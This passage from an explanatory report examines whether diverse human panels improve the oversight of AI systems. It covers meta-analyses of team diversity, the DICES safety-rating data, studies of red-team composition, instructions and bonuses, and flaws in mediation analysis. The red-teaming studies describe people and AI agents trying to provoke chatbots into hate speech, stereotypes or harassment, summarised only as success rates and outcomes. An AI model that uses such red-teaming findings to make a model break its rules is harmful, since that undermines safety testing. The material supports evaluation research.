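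The variation in results may also exaggerate how much diversity matters. Nearly all of these studies observed existing teams, where other factors can cause a correlation between diversity and performance. Profitable firms may be able to recruit more widely, which would produce a positive correlation, while struggling firms may bring in outsiders, which would produce a negative one. If these factors differ between studies, the correlations will vary widely even if diversity has little effect in any of them.

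Taken at face value, though, the spread makes local evidence more valuable. Suppose a good study of 60 of a company's own teams finds a correlation of 0.3 between mixed professions and errors caught, with a standard error of about 0.13. Combining this result with a prior centred on 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.15, raises the company's estimate from 0.024 to about 0.18. That estimate applies to one kind of diversity and one measure of performance. A rule that every team must be diverse in every respect would cover many such combinations, so its overall benefit should be much closer to the average of 0.024.

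### When the link is stronger

Since the average is so small, Wallrich and colleagues concentrated on the conditions that might make diversity useful. They expected a substantial benefit in complex tasks, because these need a wider range of knowledge. Cognitive and job-related diversity did have a more positive link with performance in complex tasks, but demographic diversity did not, and the averages stayed below 0.1. The measure of complexity was rough. It was based on how much education or professional expertise a task required, so professional sports counted as highly complex work.

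The correlation between diversity and performance averaged 0.058 in research and development teams, compared with 0.020 in other teams. The contrast was nearly the same between results that involved creativity or innovation and those that did not. A real benefit is more likely here than elsewhere, though even a correlation of 0.058 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in performance.

The averages also varied with how performance was measured. Across all the data, the average correlation with performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity and 0.014 for demographic diversity. When Wallrich and colleagues kept only objective measures, such as sports results, both averages were 0.025. People may slightly overrate teams with mixed jobs and slightly underrate demographically mixed teams, although the changes in these averages were not significant. An institution that wants to know whether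 its mixed panels work better should count the errors they catch rather than ask supervisors for their impressions.

Studies that set out to test a link between diversity and performance found a stronger one than studies that reported diversity only as background data. Researchers may choose to study diversity where they expect it to matter, or they may be more likely to build a paper around a favourable correlation. In either case, a manager who reads only papers about diversity will get too favourable a picture. Significant negative results for demographic diversity were also published only about a third as often as expected, which suggests selective publication. The true average for demographic diversity may therefore be even lower than 0.014.

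Popular accounts can distort the evidence further. The software company Cloverpop is widely quoted as finding that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* explains that the study compared diverse teams with individuals. Three people with identical backgrounds might have beaten one person just as often.

Several of the most practical questions remain open. Too few studies reported whether members felt safe speaking up, whether the organisation valued their differences, whether one person had the final say or whether the team met in person, so Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether these conditions matter. They could also say little about whether a moderate amount of diversity works best, because only 33 of the 534 English-language reports looked for a curved relationship, and only one of those properly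 tested whether performance rises and then falls as diversity increases.

### From boardrooms to review panels

Nearly half of the studies (48%) concern management teams, mostly companies' top executives, which are very different from a panel that checks AI outputs. A company's profits also depend on its competitors, its customers and the economy, so the makeup of its executive team may affect them only slightly. The average correlation was indeed lower for company finances (0.011) than for other outcomes (0.033). The number of errors a panel catches depends much more directly on its members. Composition could therefore matter more for panels than these averages suggest, but that would need to be tested.

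Some panels vote without discussion. Their members can't argue or learn from each other, so much of the research on conflict and communication doesn't apply to them. These panels' results depend on how accurate the members are and how their mistakes overlap, and the usual diversity measures capture neither. For example, three reviewers with different degrees may still overlook the same omissions.

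The type of task matters too. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, earlier research found that diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, and ability more than diversity for hard technical problems. Checking an AI system's mathematical argument resembles the second kind, so one excellent mathematician might be worth more than several weaker ones with varied backgrounds. Estimating how often a chatbot gives bad advice is closer to the first. Red teaming is more like research and development, since the team has to think of many different ways to make a system fail, so if diversity helps oversight at all, it is likely to help there.

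Teams should make good use of varied knowledge in discussion when members can check each other's claims. If one of the insurer's reviewers mentions an obscure exclusion clause, the others can look it up in the file, so the team comes close to meeting Hong and Page's assumption that a group keeps every improvement.

The searches for the 2024 meta-analysis ended in January 2023, before most of the experiments on overseeing language models. Newer results from mixed panels of AI judges can't fill the gap, because those panels contained no people.

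An institution can measure the relevant kind of diversity by having candidates for a panel check the same planted errors separately. Suppose reviewer A catches 80 errors out of 100. Reviewer B catches 75, all of which A also catches. Reviewer C catches 60, including 15 of the 20 that A misses. If a flag from either member is enough to stop an output, A and B together catch 80 errors, while A and C catch 95. C is therefore a better partner for A than B is, despite catching fewer errors alone, provided that C doesn't raise many more false alarms.

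A manager who chose by test score would have picked B, and one who chose by age, sex or degree might have picked either. But the estimate of what C adds is based on only the 20 errors that A missed and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the company compared 30 candidates this way and chose the one who looked best, some of that person's apparent advantage would be luck, so the company should retest the pair on new errors before relying on the result.

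## Who the raters and red teamers are

Researchers can plant errors to test whether a mixed panel catches more mistakes, because everyone can agree afterwards which outputs were wrong. But many safety judgements have no agreed right answer. If a chatbot tells a joke about immigrants, one rater may find it harmless and another degrading, and a researcher can't mark either wrong. So even though diversity is, on average, almost unrelated to team performance, an institution may want varied raters because a uniform group might miss a harm that other people would feel.

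That is a claim about measurement and representation. To support it, researchers have to show that people from different backgrounds judge the same output differently, and that these differences are large enough to matter compared with the disagreement among people who share a background.

### How much raters differ by background

Most safety datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104. Raters answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and politics for each conversation, and a single "yes" meant the rater had judged it unsafe.

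The raters disagreed a lot. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings therefore came from differences between conversations, and most of the rest came from people judging the same conversation differently. Raters' demographic details did little to help predict their answers. Such details helped more in other datasets, such as one of toxic comments, where age mattered most.

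*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites DICES as evidence that demographics systematically predict disagreement about safety. Differences between groups can be systematic and still be much smaller than the disagreement within them. The DICES groups were small, ranging from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white raters. On any one conversation, two groups of 22 would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

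Later studies also found group differences, but not always in the same direction. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. The gap between the two scores was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for non-white raters than for white raters. Both differences were highly significant but modest, with effect sizes of 0.155 and 0.071 out of a maximum of 1.

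*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Adding raters from a targeted group can therefore raise or lower the number of flags, so an institution shouldn't judge the change by whether flags increase.

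### How many raters each item needs

When agreement between raters is as low as 0.24, the average of five ratings has a reliability of about 0.6, and reaching 0.8 takes 13 raters. These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which also applies to airport screeners' scores.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations to find out how many ratings it takes to tell a better AI model from a worse one. They drew on ratings from DICES and two other datasets. One simulated model answered as the human raters did, and the researchers scrambled 30% of the other's answers at random. When they kept only the most common rating for each DICES conversation, they needed 5,000 ratings to tell the models apart, 40 for each of 125 conversations. When they kept the full spread of ratings, they needed only 1,000,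 100 for each of ten conversations.

No single number of raters suits every task. In a dataset of social media comments, one rating per comment was enough for the comparison based on the most common rating. A total of 500 ratings seemed enough when the researchers ignored the individual habits of people who had rated many comments, but accounting for those habits raised the figure to 2,500. Counting the insurer's 180 participants instead of its 60 teams would be a similar mistake.

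Having 100 people rate ten conversations would still be a poor safety test. The scrambled answers made the worse model slightly worse in every conversation, so almost any ten could reveal the difference. A real chatbot might do well in nearly every conversation and give dangerous advice only when somebody mentions an eating disorder. Extra raters can't notice that if an eating disorder never comes up in the ten conversations.

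### What a majority vote discards

Suppose all 22 Latino raters in DICES call a conversation unsafe, and ten of the other 82 agree. That is 32 out of 104, so the conversation counts as safe under a majority vote. The result would be the same if the 32 were spread evenly across groups, but that would suggest a borderline case rather than a harm that one group recognises. An institution can tell these cases apart only if it records who gave each rating.

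Adding raters doesn't protect a minority, because the more common view is even more likely to win a larger vote, as it was with the eleven jurors. If 40% of people would call an answer unsafe, a majority of 41 randomly chosen raters will do so only about 10% of the time.

Aroyo and colleagues also had an in-house safety expert label each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that the public would miss or applied a stricter standard than the public wants.

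Experts can also agree because they have learned the same rules. In an image dataset described in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same rating, while ratings from different demographic groups in the crowd agreed poorly with one another. The experts' agreement is a good sign that they apply the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may leave out harms that matter to users.

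### Testing for harms to one's own group

Red teamers decide what to try, so who is on a team could affect the range of harms it looks for, as well as how often its attempts succeed. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. Their 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, following instructions that a computer assembled from parts, such as which rule to try to make the chatbot break. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target. Members of that group made half of these attempts and outsiders made the other half. Both members and outsiders then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

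They found no significant difference in how often members and outsiders succeeded, but the two did judge the results differently. Members said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders, a significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which could easily be chance. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither fits two separate rates of 41%, so the separate figures are safer to use.)

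In their written explanations, members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, while outsiders more often objected when it left a user's prejudiced remark unchallenged. A panel of only members or only outsiders would probably have missed some of these problems.

When two raters' scores were far apart, a third rater read both explanations and added a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, which preserves more information than a vote does. This process also revealed that some disagreements had little to do with the raters' backgrounds. For instance, raters differed over whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule. Clearer instructions could settle that without changing who does the rating.

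Groups with similar success rates can still find different kinds of harm. Suppose members and outsiders each succeed in 40% of attempts, but members provoke one set of stereotypes and outsiders a completely different one. A mixed team would then find more kinds of harm than either group alone, but its success rate would still be 40%, so a company that reports only success rates would miss the benefit.

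### Instructions and bonuses

A varied team may still test for only a small range of problems if its instructions are narrow. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* worked in a team of four checking a chatbot that comments on social media posts. Each member had an assigned list of keywords, and the team's discussions stayed within those lists. Few interviewees had used research on actual users to decide what to look for.

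Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of conversations from their red-teaming exercise with samples from earlier ones. About a quarter of their conversations fell into a group about women and gender or racial bias, compared with about 1% of conversations from a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The group about account passwords and security contained 10 of their conversations and 476 from DEF CON. The exercises also had different participants and chatbots, so the difference can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

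*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* better isolates the effect of instructions, although its attackers were AI agents, not people. The researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms in more or less detail, then ran 22,500 attacks on five AI models. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest descriptions, 16.1% with intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). The researchers conclude that a red-teaming exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions never mentioned.

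Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%). But whether the instructions had examples depended on which of the five original sets the researchers started from, so this is a comparison of five texts, however many attacks they ran. People may also react to examples differently from AI agents. They might imitate the examples, which could raise the success rate but narrow the range of attacks they try.

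Managers could instead pay red teamers to look where their colleagues haven't. Walter (2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet, reported in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In all, 1,075 online workers tried to make a chatbot produce harassing text. Some earned a bonus that depended only on how harassing the text was. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the harassment score by a novelty score, which measured how much the text differed from what others in the same group had already found. Novelty could only lower the bonus in the first experiment and only raise it in the second, so a difference in pay was unlikely to explain the same result in both.

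| | First experiment: ordinary bonus | First experiment: novelty bonus | Second experiment: ordinary bonus | Second experiment: novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus barely changed novelty, and the combined score fell by about a fifth in each experiment. Walter describes both falls as significant even in a two-sided test, but the p-values were .050 and .074. The two experiments gave very similar results, so the fall may well be real, but the safer conclusion is that the bonus brought no overall benefit.

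Less effort doesn't seem to explain this. People with the novelty bonus sent somewhat fewer messages per chat than the others in the first experiment (8.5 against 9.3), but about as many in the second (9.5 against 9.7).

When the researchers counted only text above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's results were more varied in most comparisons. This hints at better coverage, but the gap was usually around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter also weakens the random assignment, because people who could still provoke harassment while pursuing novelty may have been unusually skilled. In both groups, the better-paid half of participants produced nearly all of the combined score. Some gap was inevitable because pay depended on results, but one this wide suggests that a company should test red teamers' skill before adjusting their bonuses. However, the participants were not professionals,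 and the chatbot was an older one with loose safeguards.

### What a few people can establish

A single person can show that a team has missed a kind of harm. If a rater who uses a wheelchair points out that a chatbot's evacuation advice sends everyone to the stairs, colleagues can check the advice at once, without a larger sample. This is a good reason to choose people deliberately. If one person in ten would notice a problem, there is a 59% chance that none of five people picked at random would notice it, and still a 12% chance with 20 people.

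A small red-teaming study can't show how common a harm is in ordinary use. The conversations in DICES and STAR came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, so flagging half of them doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations are harmful. To estimate that share, a company would need a random sample of real conversations.

Finding the best mix of people is harder still. Aroyo and colleagues recruited from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. There are 4,368 ways to fill a panel of five from 12 groups, even before considering sex, occupation or skill, and an experiment can compare only a few of them. Weidinger and colleagues had good evidence that group members and outsiders judge hate speech differently, but a company can't work out from that how many of each to hire.

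Interviews have similar limits. In *Organization Matters*, a red teamer describes how managers gradually gave women the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography after men said it was affecting their lives and health. Only two of the 17 people interviewed were women. The account shows that a team's makeup can reflect who managers think will tolerate the work, but not how often this happens.

### Are demographic categories the right ones?

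Age, sex and ethnicity are crude proxies for people's knowledge and experience. They predicted little in DICES, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* found that experts disagreed because of their professional frameworks, not their demographics. A panel of clinicians could be balanced by age and ethnicity and still all favor the same approach to treatment.

Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as proxies for the social experiences that shape people's opinions, because those experiences are difficult to measure directly and people from similar backgrounds often have similar ones. Weidinger and colleagues go further and treat lived experience as a form of expertise. They had medical professionals judge medical answers, fact-checkers judge claims about public affairs, and members of a targeted group judge hate speech against it.

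This defence is convincing for insults and stereotypes, which members of the group have probably encountered before, but much weaker for judging whether a chatbot has recommended the right dose of a drug. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people a harm affects have a stronger claim to judge it. That could justify including them even if their ratings matched everyone else's, so a study of rating differences can't settle whether they should be included.

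Professional expertise has gaps too. A red teamer in *Organization Matters* had worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but receiving them from an AI system often left users confused or dissatisfied.

Institutions could test how well demographic categories stand in for relevant experience by asking raters about that experience, such as whether they have been the target of slurs or have used a mental health service. If the answers predict the ratings and demographics add nothing, the institution can recruit by experience. If demographics still improve the prediction, the questions have probably missed something that the institution would lose by dropping the categories.

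## Whether a study can show why a team did better

Suppose a company runs a good experiment and finds that panels with mixed professional backgrounds catch more errors in AI outputs than uniform panels do. Recruiting mixed panels is slow and expensive. If they do better because their members voice more disagreement, the company could instead require every panel to raise objections before it approves an output. But if they do better because one member knows contract law, that rule would not help.

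The company therefore has a practical reason to look for the mediator, meaning the feature of mixed panels that improves their results. Researchers in psychology and management often report a mediator, usually based on a technique called mediation analysis. This technique can yield convincing evidence for a mechanism that doesn't exist, even in a randomised experiment with thousands of teams.

### Three regressions

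A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding fixed any others in the equation. Mediation analysis uses three regressions. Let T be 1 for a mixed panel and 0 for a uniform one, M the amount of disagreement its members voice, and Y the number of errors it catches. Leaving out the constants, the equations are:

- **M = aT + error**, where a is how much more disagreement mixed panels voice
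- **Y = cT + error**, where c is the total effect, or how many more errors mixed panels catch
- **Y = c′T + bM + error**, where b is how errors caught change with disagreement among panels of the same type, and c′ is the direct effect, the difference between mixed and uniform panels that voice equal disagreement

The indirect effect is a × b, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If mixed panels voice four more objections per session (a), and each extra objection goes with 0.2 more errors caught (b), the indirect effect is 0.8 errors. If the total effect is one error, researchers will report that disagreement explains 80% of the benefit. When the indirect effect is clearly above zero and the direct effect is about zero, they call the result full mediation.

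Random assignment makes the estimates of a and c trustworthy, but not the estimate of b. Nobody randomised disagreement, so b compares panels that chose to argue a lot with panels that argued little, which may differ in many other ways.

### A mechanism that isn't there

Motivation is one such difference. Motivated panels argue more, and they also read more carefully. Let U be a panel's motivation, which the researchers haven't measured, and suppose that the true relationships are

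M = T + U + noise

Y = 0.5T + U + noise

U and the two noise terms are unrelated to each other and to T, and each has a variance of 1. Disagreement doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so making a panel argue more would not help it catch a single extra error. Mixed panels really do catch half an error more, but for some other reason. The regressions give the following results, apart from chance variation:

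1. Motivation and noise average out between the randomly assigned groups, so mixed panels voice 1 unit more disagreement, and a = 1.
2. For the same reason, mixed panels catch 0.5 more errors, and c = 0.5.
3. Among panels of one type, disagreement varies because of motivation and noise, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Disagreement and errors caught have only motivation in common, so their covariance is 1. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so b = 1/2, although the true effect of disagreement is zero.
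4. The indirect effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
5. The direct effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The researchers would report that disagreement fully mediated the effect, meaning that mixed panels did better only because they disagreed more. A company that believed this might stop recruiting mixed panels and make uniform ones argue instead, and it would lose the whole benefit of mixing.

The direct effect disappears because, among panels with the same disagreement score, uniform panels tend to be more motivated than mixed ones. Suppose a mixed panel and a uniform panel both score 2 for disagreement. Being mixed accounts for 1 of the mixed panel's 2 units, so motivation and noise together account for the other 1. In the uniform panel, they account for both units. Motivation and noise vary equally, so the best guess is that each contributed half, which puts motivation at 0.5 in the mixed panel and 1 in the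 uniform one. The mixed panel's expected score for errors caught is therefore 1, with 0.5 from the direct effect of being mixed and 0.5 from motivation. The uniform panel's expected score is also 1, all from motivation, so its extra motivation exactly offsets the mixed panel's direct advantage.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the same intuition with two calculus students. Alexa's class was randomly assigned weekly quizzes and Siri's was not, but both students studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that long without quizzes, so she probably likes mathematics more and will probably get the better grade. Quizzes help students, but among students who have studied equally long, having had quizzes predicts a lower grade. Simonsohn also simulated an experiment in which the mediator had no effect, and the standard method estimated that it carried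 100% of the treatment's effect.

Simonsohn thinks this problem alone probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses. Charles Judd and David Kenny described it in 1981, but according to Simonsohn, the 1986 paper that made mediation analysis popular, which Kenny co-wrote, didn't mention it. John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha discussed it at length in 2010, along with the method's other weaknesses.

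Small studies are especially likely to mislead here. With 30 mixed and 30 uniform panels, researchers would find both a and b significant, and so find the false mechanism, about three times in four, but they would detect the real total effect only about 27% of the time. A larger sample would not correct the mistake, because with 6,000 panels they would find the same false mechanism almost every time, with a narrow confidence interval around 0.5.

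### Other ways to get the mechanism wrong

Catching errors may cause disagreement as well as result from it, because finding an error gives a panel something to argue about. If the researchers have only the three totals for each panel, they can't tell which came first. In the example, they could swap M and Y and conclude that catching errors explains a quarter of the extra disagreement in mixed panels. That would also be false, but both models would fit the data equally well. Counting only the objections that members raise before anyone finds an error would help, though motivated panels would still raise more of them.

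Mixed panels may also differ from uniform ones in several ways at once. Perhaps their members take less for granted and open the claims file more often. If the panels that open the file most also argue most, the regression will count errors that people found by reading the file as an effect of disagreement. Researchers can control for how often panels open the file, but only if they recorded it.

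Measuring motivation doesn't fully solve the original problem unless the measure is very good. Suppose the researchers in the example had given everyone a motivation questionnaire, and half the variation in its scores was noise. Adding those scores to the regression would cut the false indirect effect from 0.5 to 0.33, not to zero. Noise in the measure of disagreement can also hide a real mechanism. If disagreement truly produced the whole benefit, but half the variation in its ratings among panels of the same type was noise, the estimated indirect effect through disagreement would be only half the benefit.

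A real mechanism is also hard to detect because the study has to find two links. The insurer's experiment, with 30 teams on each side, had a little less than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If each link has that chance of being detected, the study will find both less than a quarter of the time. When it does, the estimates will usually be too large, and the indirect effect, which is their product, will be overstated even more. If each estimate is 1.4 times its true size, the indirect effect will be about twice its true size.

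Multiplying two averages can mislead if teams respond differently, even when both averages are unbiased. Suppose that in half of a company's offices, mixing a panel adds two objections per session, but the objections don't help catch any errors. In the other half, each objection helps catch one more error, but mixing a panel adds no objections. On average, mixing adds one objection and each objection helps catch half an error, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated gain of 0.5 errors caught per session. Yet the actual gain through objections is zero in every office, since 2 × 0 and 0 × 1 are both zero.

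### Sixty pairs and one chatbot

These problems arose in an experiment on how to share out AI tools. Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, had 120 students at a Chinese university write press releases in pairs. They concluded that pairs did best when only one partner could use an AI chatbot. Their explanation was that unequal access led to more negative remarks, which made the partners' thinking more diverse.

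All 60 pairs first wrote a release about an electric bicycle without AI. They then wrote one about augmented-reality glasses, and for this task the researchers randomly gave the chatbot to one member in 40 pairs and to both members in 20. The three conditions in the abstract (no access, unequal access and full access) were therefore not three randomly assigned groups, since the no-access condition was every pair's first task. Three marketing professionals who didn't know the conditions rated each text from 1 to 7.

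| | No access (all 60 pairs, first task) | One member had access (40 pairs, second task) | Both had access (20 pairs, second task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| "Cognitive diversity" | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.510 |

The comparison between the last two columns is randomised. For these students and this task, giving the chatbot to one member instead of both improved quality by 0.4 points and saved about five minutes. The 95% interval for quality runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the advantage could be slight or fairly large. The two groups' average ratings on the first task were almost identical, at 4.96 and 5.03, which is some reassurance that chance hadn't put the better writers in one group.

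The comparison with no access is much weaker. By the second task, the pairs had met, practised and written one press release together, and they were now writing about a different product. Practice may explain some of the 20 minutes they saved. Han and Ren had experts check that the two products were similarly difficult, but acknowledge the difference could still have affected the results and suggest balancing the tasks in future work. Having half the pairs write about the glasses first would have controlled for the difference between products but not for practice.

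The explanation for the better texts depends on mediation analysis. Assistants classified everything the partners said, and counted disagreement, tension and antagonism as negative. The share of negative remarks was 2.8 percentage points higher with unequal access than with full access, or about one extra negative remark in every 36. Cognitive diversity came from a computer program that compared all of one partner's words with all of the other's and gave a higher score when they were less alike. Multiplying the links in the chain gives

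0.028 × 0.811 × 2.653 ≈ 0.06 points of quality

That is about 15% of the 0.4-point gap. A shorter path, from unequal access to cognitive diversity to quality, accounts for another 0.28 points, or 70%.

Randomisation supports only the first step of each path, from access to conversation. Unequal access produced more negative remarks and less similar speech than full access, but this doesn't show that either difference improved the writing. Partners who cared about the task may have argued more, brought up more varied ideas and also polished the text. Han and Ren adjusted for gender, marketing experience and the students' own ranking of their skills, but none of these measures effort well. They could have used each pair's rating on the first task to adjust for writing ability, but they treated those texts as the no-access condition instead.

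The study also measured both mediators from the same conversation, so their order is an assumption. Partners who think differently will probably disagree more, so that step of the chain may run in the opposite direction. It's debatable whether the program measured thinking at all. If one partner reads out the chatbot's suggestions and the other asks questions about them, their words will differ a good deal even if they have the same opinion of the product.

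The table also suggests a different explanation. Pairs with unequal access had only slightly more cognitive diversity than pairs without AI, and the difference was not significant. Giving both partners access lowered diversity. Perhaps two people with the same chatbot talked about similar suggestions, as Han and Ren propose, or perhaps they had two drafts to reconcile. Having a single draft to work on could explain why pairs with unequal access wrote better text in less time, even if disagreement did not help.

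The proposed explanation for the time saved is that one partner asked most of the questions. The measure was the number of questions from the partner who asked more, divided by the number from the other. But short conversations tend to give lopsided ratios by chance. Suppose both partners are equally likely to ask any question. If they ask four questions in all, one will ask at least three times as many as the other about 63% of the time. If they ask 12, that will happen only about 15% of the time. Pairs that finish quickly probably ask fewer questions, so working fast could cause the lopsided ratio rather than result from it. Han and Ren repeated the analysis with the difference in questions divided by the total and found a similar result, but that measure has the same flaw.

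The paper advises managers to treat task-related disagreement between people with and without AI as a possible source of creativity rather than suppress it. The experiment did not test this advice, though it may be good. A company could test it by giving everyone the chatbot and asking a random half of its pairs to write down their own ideas before opening it. If those pairs wrote better texts than the others, the company could get the benefit without taking the chatbot away from half its staff.

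### What pooled studies find about diversity

Diversity is usually thought to help teams by increasing the exchange of information and to hurt them by dividing members into camps. If these two effects are about equally strong, they could cancel out, which would explain why the average link between diversity and performance is so close to zero.

Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, tested this idea on 218 non-experimental studies covering 37,192 teams. They used a structural equation model to estimate, all at once, the links from six kinds of diversity to the two mechanisms and from the mechanisms to performance. Of the 12 links from diversity to a mechanism, only one was significant. Ethnically diverse teams exchanged slightly less information (−0.07), the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

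Both mechanisms were clearly related to performance. Information exchange correlated at 0.34 with ratings of performance and 0.27 with objective measures, while division into camps correlated at −0.27 and −0.30. So teams that share information and don't divide into camps tend to perform better, but the more diverse teams in these studies were not noticeably better or worse at either. This is evidence against diversity having two strong effects that cancel out.

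It doesn't rule out smaller effects, because each link between diversity and a mechanism rests on only 7 to 19 studies. For differences in members' jobs, the correlation with information exchange was 0.05, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.18. Even if the true figure is at the top of that range, and information exchange causes the better ratings, this path would add only about 0.18 × 0.34 = 0.06 to the correlation between diversity and performance. The measures were also indirect. Few studies asked about camps, so Reineke and colleagues mostly used low cohesion or weak commitment to the team instead, and a team can lack cohesion without splitting into camps.

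Other pooled studies, including the one by Traylor and colleagues, find more support for the harmful mechanism. In *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance*, Triana, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked at differences in personality, values and culture in 24,425 teams. Teams with greater differences tended to have more conflict and less constructive teamwork, and the researchers report that the differences were indirectly related to performance through each.

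The best support for both mechanisms comes from studies of senior executives. *Opening the Black Box* pools 51 studies of top management teams and finds that differences in members' work backgrounds are associated with both more information exchange and more division into camps. Its structural equation model also supports both mechanisms as paths from diversity to company performance. When Reineke and colleagues analyzed types of team separately, each analysis had only three or four studies of top managers, so it could easily have missed this pattern. But executives who plan strategy together for years are very different from a panel that meets for an hour to check AI outputs.

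Pooling makes these correlations more precise but not causal. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies of the mechanisms through which diversity affects teams. The studies averaged 85 teams each, and researchers had manipulated diversity in only 18% of them. In most of the others, a confounder could explain even the link from diversity to the mechanism. Researchers also disagree about which factors are mechanisms and which are conditions. Some treat a team's habit of reviewing its own goals and methods as a result of diversity, in which case a manager should leave mixed teams enough time for it. Others treat it as something a team needs before diversity can help, in which case the manager should set up the reviews. Reinert and colleagues found the same confusion about the role of members feeling safe to speak up.

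### Would requiring disagreement work?

Studies of disagreement are more relevant than studies of diversity to the company that hopes to replace mixed panels with a rule about objections. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) pooled research on conflict in teams and found an average correlation of −0.09 between disagreement about the task and performance, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.04. Earlier pooled estimates varied, from −0.23 in a 2003 analysis of 25 samples to −0.01 in a 2012 analysis of 95.

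The correlation between disagreement and team performance again varies a lot around the average. Yuan and colleagues expect 80% of true correlations to lie between −0.48 and 0.30. If the correlations follow a bell curve, teams that disagree more do better in nearly four settings out of ten. The correlation was more negative where arguments about the task tended to go along with personal conflict. A manager who orders people to object to each other's work can't be sure of avoiding personal conflict.

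These correlations don't show that disagreement harms teams, for much the same reason that the false mediation result didn't show that it helps them. A team with an unusually difficult case may argue more and make more mistakes. People who know their team did badly may also remember its arguments more clearly. Consistent with this, the link was more negative when members rated their own team's performance and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. So the company has no good reason to expect much from its rule, though it also has no proof that the rule would fail.

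### Better tests of a mechanism

Mediation analysis is arguably useful for narrowing down the possible explanations. In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect of mixing panels on voiced disagreement is as trustworthy as the estimated total effect on errors caught. If mixed panels catch more errors but voice no more disagreement than uniform ones, more disagreement is unlikely to be the reason, provided the study is large enough to rule out a meaningful difference. The insurer's researchers could then drop that explanation and look at others. A positive result would justify running another experiment, but not yet changing how panels work.

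Researchers can also ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result away. Simonsohn recommends a 2010 paper in which Kosuke Imai and colleagues developed this kind of sensitivity analysis. It uses the correlation (ρ) between the parts of M and Y that the equations leave unexplained. The standard method assumes that ρ is zero. In the example, the indirect effect for any other value is 0.5 − ρ × √(0.75/(1 − ρ²)), which gives the following results:

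| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.35 |

The true correlation in the example is 0.5, because motivation supplies half of the unexplained variance in both disagreement and errors caught. The researchers couldn't learn this from their data, since every row fits equally well. They would have to argue about whether motivation, skill and other unmeasured factors could plausibly produce a correlation that high, and in research on teams such factors often could. The calculation also assumes that the equations are otherwise right, so it doesn't cover cases where mixing a panel makes people open the file more often and reading it then leads them both to disagree and to catch errors.

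The most direct remedy is to manipulate the mediator. The company could randomly assign mixed and uniform panels either to work as usual or to follow a rule that every member must raise an objection before the panel approves an output. In the example, mixed panels would catch half an error more than uniform ones with or without the rule, and the rule wouldn't help either kind of panel catch more. The company would then see that it couldn't use the rule as a substitute for mixed panels.

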